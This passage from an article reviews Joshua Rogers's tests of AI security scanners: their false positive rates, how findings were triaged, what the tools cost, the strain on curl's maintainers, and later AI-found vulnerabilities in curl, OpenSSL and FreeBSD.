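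Rogers nevertheless lists "low false positive rates" among his main conclusions. He explains further on that he means low compared with older analyzers he has used, but he doesn't name them or give their rates. The comparison is plausible, since even 50% would be better than the rates Corgea's white paper cites for commercial analyzers. On the podcast he put the rate for the better AI tools at 10% to 20%, and the 20% he quotes for curl is at the top of that range.

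His rates also depend on which findings he counted as real. He told Bressers that code can be wrong and need fixing even if nobody can trigger the bug. A team that wants only exploitable flaws would reject far more findings. Stenberg reports in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* that curl received seven security reports that week and confirmed one. He thought the quality of recent reports was high, but many described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

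Rogers argued that some false alarms are useful. His example is a line of PHP in code that Opera Software has put on GitHub. The line passes a value through `escape()`, which neutralises characters that have a special meaning in a database query, and then through `intval()`, which turns whatever it receives into a whole number. Corgea warned that the second step might undo the first and allow SQL injection. Injection isn't possible here because a whole number contains nothing an attacker could use. For example, `intval()` turns "7 OR 1=1" into 7. But the alarm drew attention to `escape()`, which serves no purpose there. Rogers sees alarms like this as pointers to fragile or confused code that a developer can harden.

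That is worth the few seconds that someone who knows PHP would need to check the alarm. It is less worthwhile when the alarm involves several files and someone spends an hour confirming that nothing is wrong. Removing a redundant function call also doesn't make any user safer.

### Sorting the findings

Rogers often worked on software he didn't know well, and sometimes he understood every word of a finding but not what it meant as a whole. When he asked ChatGPT whether such a finding was real, he also told it to list search commands for him to run if it needed to see more of the code. He pasted back the results, which included function definitions and calls missing from the finding's description. He writes that this cut his triage time drastically, but he gives no measurements.

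A second model's opinion is weak evidence, since it may repeat the first one's mistake. Rogers said in October 2025 that language models tend to insist that something is real, and that ChatGPT has this problem more than the good scanners do. That December he blogged about engineers who had trusted ChatGPT over technical evidence of a data leak involving the nginx web server. Rogers also asked ChatGPT to write a short program that triggered the bug, which was a sounder check because a crash doesn't depend on either model's judgement.

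Rogers ignored the scanners' severity ratings. A one-byte read past the end of a block of memory, which he considered barely worth noting, could be rated critical. He could do without the ratings because even a very large codebase produced at most 200 to 250 findings, and he went through them all. A company with hundreds of repositories would need the ratings to decide what to read first. His advice that security teams block pull requests with high-severity findings also relies on them. If the ratings are as erratic as he describes, that rule would hold up harmless changes and let some dangerous ones through.

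Most of the products also suggest fixes, which Rogers found most useful as explanations. He could often understand a problem from the changed line when the description was unclear. The patches tended to fix the immediate problem but not its cause elsewhere in the program, and he didn't think he had forwarded any of them unchanged. He wants developers to write the final fix themselves so that they stay familiar with their own code. Stenberg also finds that AI-generated patches are usually incomplete, but he still advises people reporting vulnerabilities to include one, because a patch that is 80% right saves the maintainers work.

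Rogers preferred Corgea for examining a single finding. Its descriptions were short, it highlighted the relevant code, and its diagram of how data moved through the program was easier to use. ZeroPath found the most bugs, but its findings were harder to check. Its descriptions were long and hard to follow, although the extra detail helped when he pasted them into ChatGPT. It often highlighted too much code, and it showed only one function even when a bug involved three. ZeroPath did have better dashboards for managers who track totals across many projects.

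### Subscription prices and the price of checking

Rogers recalled on the podcast that a customer could scan 25 repositories for about $200 a month, which is $8 each, although he said roughly $9. He was discussing Almanax, Corgea and ZeroPath together and didn't say which company charged that price. Bressers replied that traditional analyzers often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. In his October follow-up, Rogers put the price of a commercial AI scanner at $40 to $50 per developer. SaaSworthy's *ZeroPath Pricing*, a software directory entry last updated in 2025, lists the Team plan at $40 a month, which matches Rogers's figure if that price was also per developer.

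Rogers expected prices to rise, and ZeroPath's did. By spring 2026, its Team plan cost at least $1,000 a month plus $60 per developer, or $1,600 for a team of ten. At Rogers's rate, assuming it was monthly, the same team would have paid $400 to $500. ZeroPath's August 2026 price list includes unlimited repositories in the Team plan, so a company with hundreds of them may still find it cheap. A lone researcher with 25 small projects would pay $1,060 a month, about five times the price Rogers remembered, unless ZeroPath's pay-as-you-go credits were cheaper.

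Some open-source projects now pay nothing for AI scans. Rogers had suggested that vendors give them free access as advertising. Stenberg says that by May 2026 donors were providing curl's AI scans for free. In the autumn, curl also joined OSS-Scanner. Stenberg describes it as a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source programs on its own machines and reports its findings to the maintainers.

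Even at the higher prices, the subscription can cost less than the time spent checking findings. If a scan produces 250 findings and each takes ten minutes to check, the work takes almost 42 hours and costs about $2,100 at $50 an hour. The scan itself would cost $8 at Rogers's price. Ten minutes may be optimistic, since a developer who commented on Stenberg's blog allowed 30 to 90 minutes for each AI security report.

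### What the reports cost maintainers

The person who buys the scanner often passes the checking on to someone else. Rogers triaged the curl findings himself at first. After he had sent about 15, Stenberg asked where they were coming from, learned about the scanners, and asked for the full results so that he could sort them himself. Few open-source maintainers are in Stenberg's position, since he works on curl full-time and had asked for the results.

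When Rogers reported about 50 issues in Squid after his earlier manual audit, the developers thanked him but said they had neither the time nor the money to fix any of them. He offered patches and worked through the issues with them, which took two and a half years. At that pace, fixing the more than 200 bugs that ZeroPath later found in Squid would take ten years, although many of them are probably easier to fix than the earlier vulnerabilities.

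Rogers saw no reason to hurry, because the bugs had been there for years and nobody would otherwise fix them. That was reasonable when finding them took a skilled auditor, but waiting is riskier now that an attacker can run the same kind of scanner. Qualys's independent discovery of the sudo flaw shows that two parties can find the same old bug within months of each other.

In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl's overstretched maintainers would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. The project closed its submission form and ignored reports sent by email. Stenberg wrote that if there were an emergency, the team would read about it in August. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get security help.

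Stenberg had given the reasons in *The pressure* (2026). Curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each one, he had to verify the claim and judge its importance. If the bug was real, he also had to write a fix, work out when it had entered the code, write a public advisory and keep the reporter informed. He was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had told him for the first time that his hours worried her.

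Bad reports stopped being the main problem in 2026. In 2025, Stenberg had found that fewer than one in twenty reports described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. The 2026 reports were much better and therefore harder to dismiss. A lower false positive rate doesn't save the maintainers work, because a correct report leads to more work than a wrong one. PentesterLab commented that AI makes reports easier to produce without making them equally easy to verify. Stenberg did see a benefit, since every real report helps improve curl.

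The break went well. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *What the bliss taught us* that the team felt relieved within days, only one report arrived in his private inbox, and no emergency came up. Several other projects also took a break. But the reports kept coming afterwards, and from 26 October curl required people to submit low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where more people could help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit the weaknesses, but the maintainers were overloaded and saw no end to the reports. Many of the new reports described combinations of options that an AI model had put together and no real program was likely to use.

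Rogers's lists did not cause this flood, which began around March 2026, and he had agreed with Stenberg how to deliver them. Even careful reporters can disagree with maintainers about what counts as a vulnerability. In August, Rogers (2026) described four reports he had made to jsoup, a Java library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The maintainer closed all four, saying they weren't vulnerabilities, although two led to ordinary fixes. One attack worked only if a developer had changed the default settings to allow two unusual kinds of page element. Rogers doesn't say whether he used AI to find the four issues.

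### The ranking and the later tests

Rogers ranked ZeroPath first, Corgea second and Almanax third, but recommended trying all three because they solve different problems. In the follow-up a month later, he still thought the tools were most valuable for exposing mismatches between intent and code.

By then he had tried two more products. He ranked DryRun second or third, but he based that only on pull-request scans, so the ranking is not really comparable with the others.

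Ghost Security's product did badly in Rogers's tests. The company told him it was only for web applications, so he scanned one built with React, a JavaScript toolkit for user interfaces. Every finding was false. One warned that an ordinary link allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run hostile code. The company said it had added this kind of scan only days before, and it apparently withdrew React support after he complained. He then tried a Java application and got so many false alarms that he gave up looking for real flaws.

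Rogers also listed AISLE but did not test it because it had launched only days earlier. He joined the company after the 2025 ranking, so his later writing about AI scanners comes from someone with a stake in them.

### How his forecasts have held up

Rogers wrote that he already saw AI scanners as a replacement for dependency checking, also called software composition analysis. A simple dependency checker compares a program's third-party packages with a database of CVEs and raises an alarm for every match, even if the program never uses the vulnerable part. ZeroPath could often work out whether the program was affected. It was the only scanner Rogers remembered being any good at this, but he hadn't looked into this much and couldn't tell whether it covered packages that other packages bring in. ZeroPath still sells dependency checking as a separate product from its code scanner, so in its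 case AI has improved dependency checking without making it unnecessary.

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Rogers expected AI scanners to replace much of the testers' source-code review, and probably many of the testers. He thought the scanners could already do so for less critical code. The remaining testers would look for holes in whole systems, where the hard part is knowing what to attack.

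Evidence from 2026 supports Rogers on the scanners' ability to find flaws. In January, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced twelve new vulnerabilities. The company AISLE says its system found all of them, in an account that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Running code this way requires so many conditions that a crash is much more likely, but Stenberg called the flaw one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. He released the next version two weeks early, and it also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

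The startups that Rogers compared now compete with companies such as Anthropic, whose general-purpose models do similar work. Stenberg wrote in May that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws. In *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, he describes a week in which an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits examined curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer reported 22 issues, and the curl project treated one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

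Specialised systems may still have an edge over general-purpose models. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE counts eight security advisories issued by the FreeBSD operating system project in April 2026. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had found three of the flaws with Claude, and Rogers had found three with AISLE's system. Fort was promoting his own product, and three flaws each are too few to settle which approach is better. But a buyer in late 2026 has to compare ZeroPath with a general-purpose model as well as with Corgea, so Rogers's ranking is less useful than it was.

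Rogers advised teams to treat a scanner like a human reviewer, telling it about unusual dependencies, and to always keep a person involved. AISLE worked this way on FreeBSD. Its AI agents found and assessed the flaws, its researchers confirmed that they mattered, and Rogers wrote a demonstration and reported them. Curl uses AI reviews of proposed changes in addition to human ones. In these cases, AI took over much of the searching, but people still did the checking. The cases all involve famous open-source projects, so they are poor evidence about whether ordinary companies now hire fewer penetration testers.

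Rogers's later posts show no change of mind about using AI to find flaws. He criticizes people who don't check what it produces, as in a November 2025 post about an AI-written pull request at the login company Okta that contained invented details and broken code. In an August 2026 essay, he answers the objection that an exploit found with AI isn't really the finder's discovery by comparing the AI to the shoes a marathon runner wears.

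His approach to reporting has changed more, at least for neglected software. In July 2026 he published details of 33 flaws in cJSON, a C library for reading a common data format, with a working demonstration of each. He had found them with a mixture of AI, manual review and fuzzing. He had worked through Squid's flaws with its developers, but he did not do this for cJSON, where development had mostly stopped four years earlier and reports of some of the flaws had gone unanswered for years. He advised anyone who uses cJSON on untrusted data to consider replacing it.
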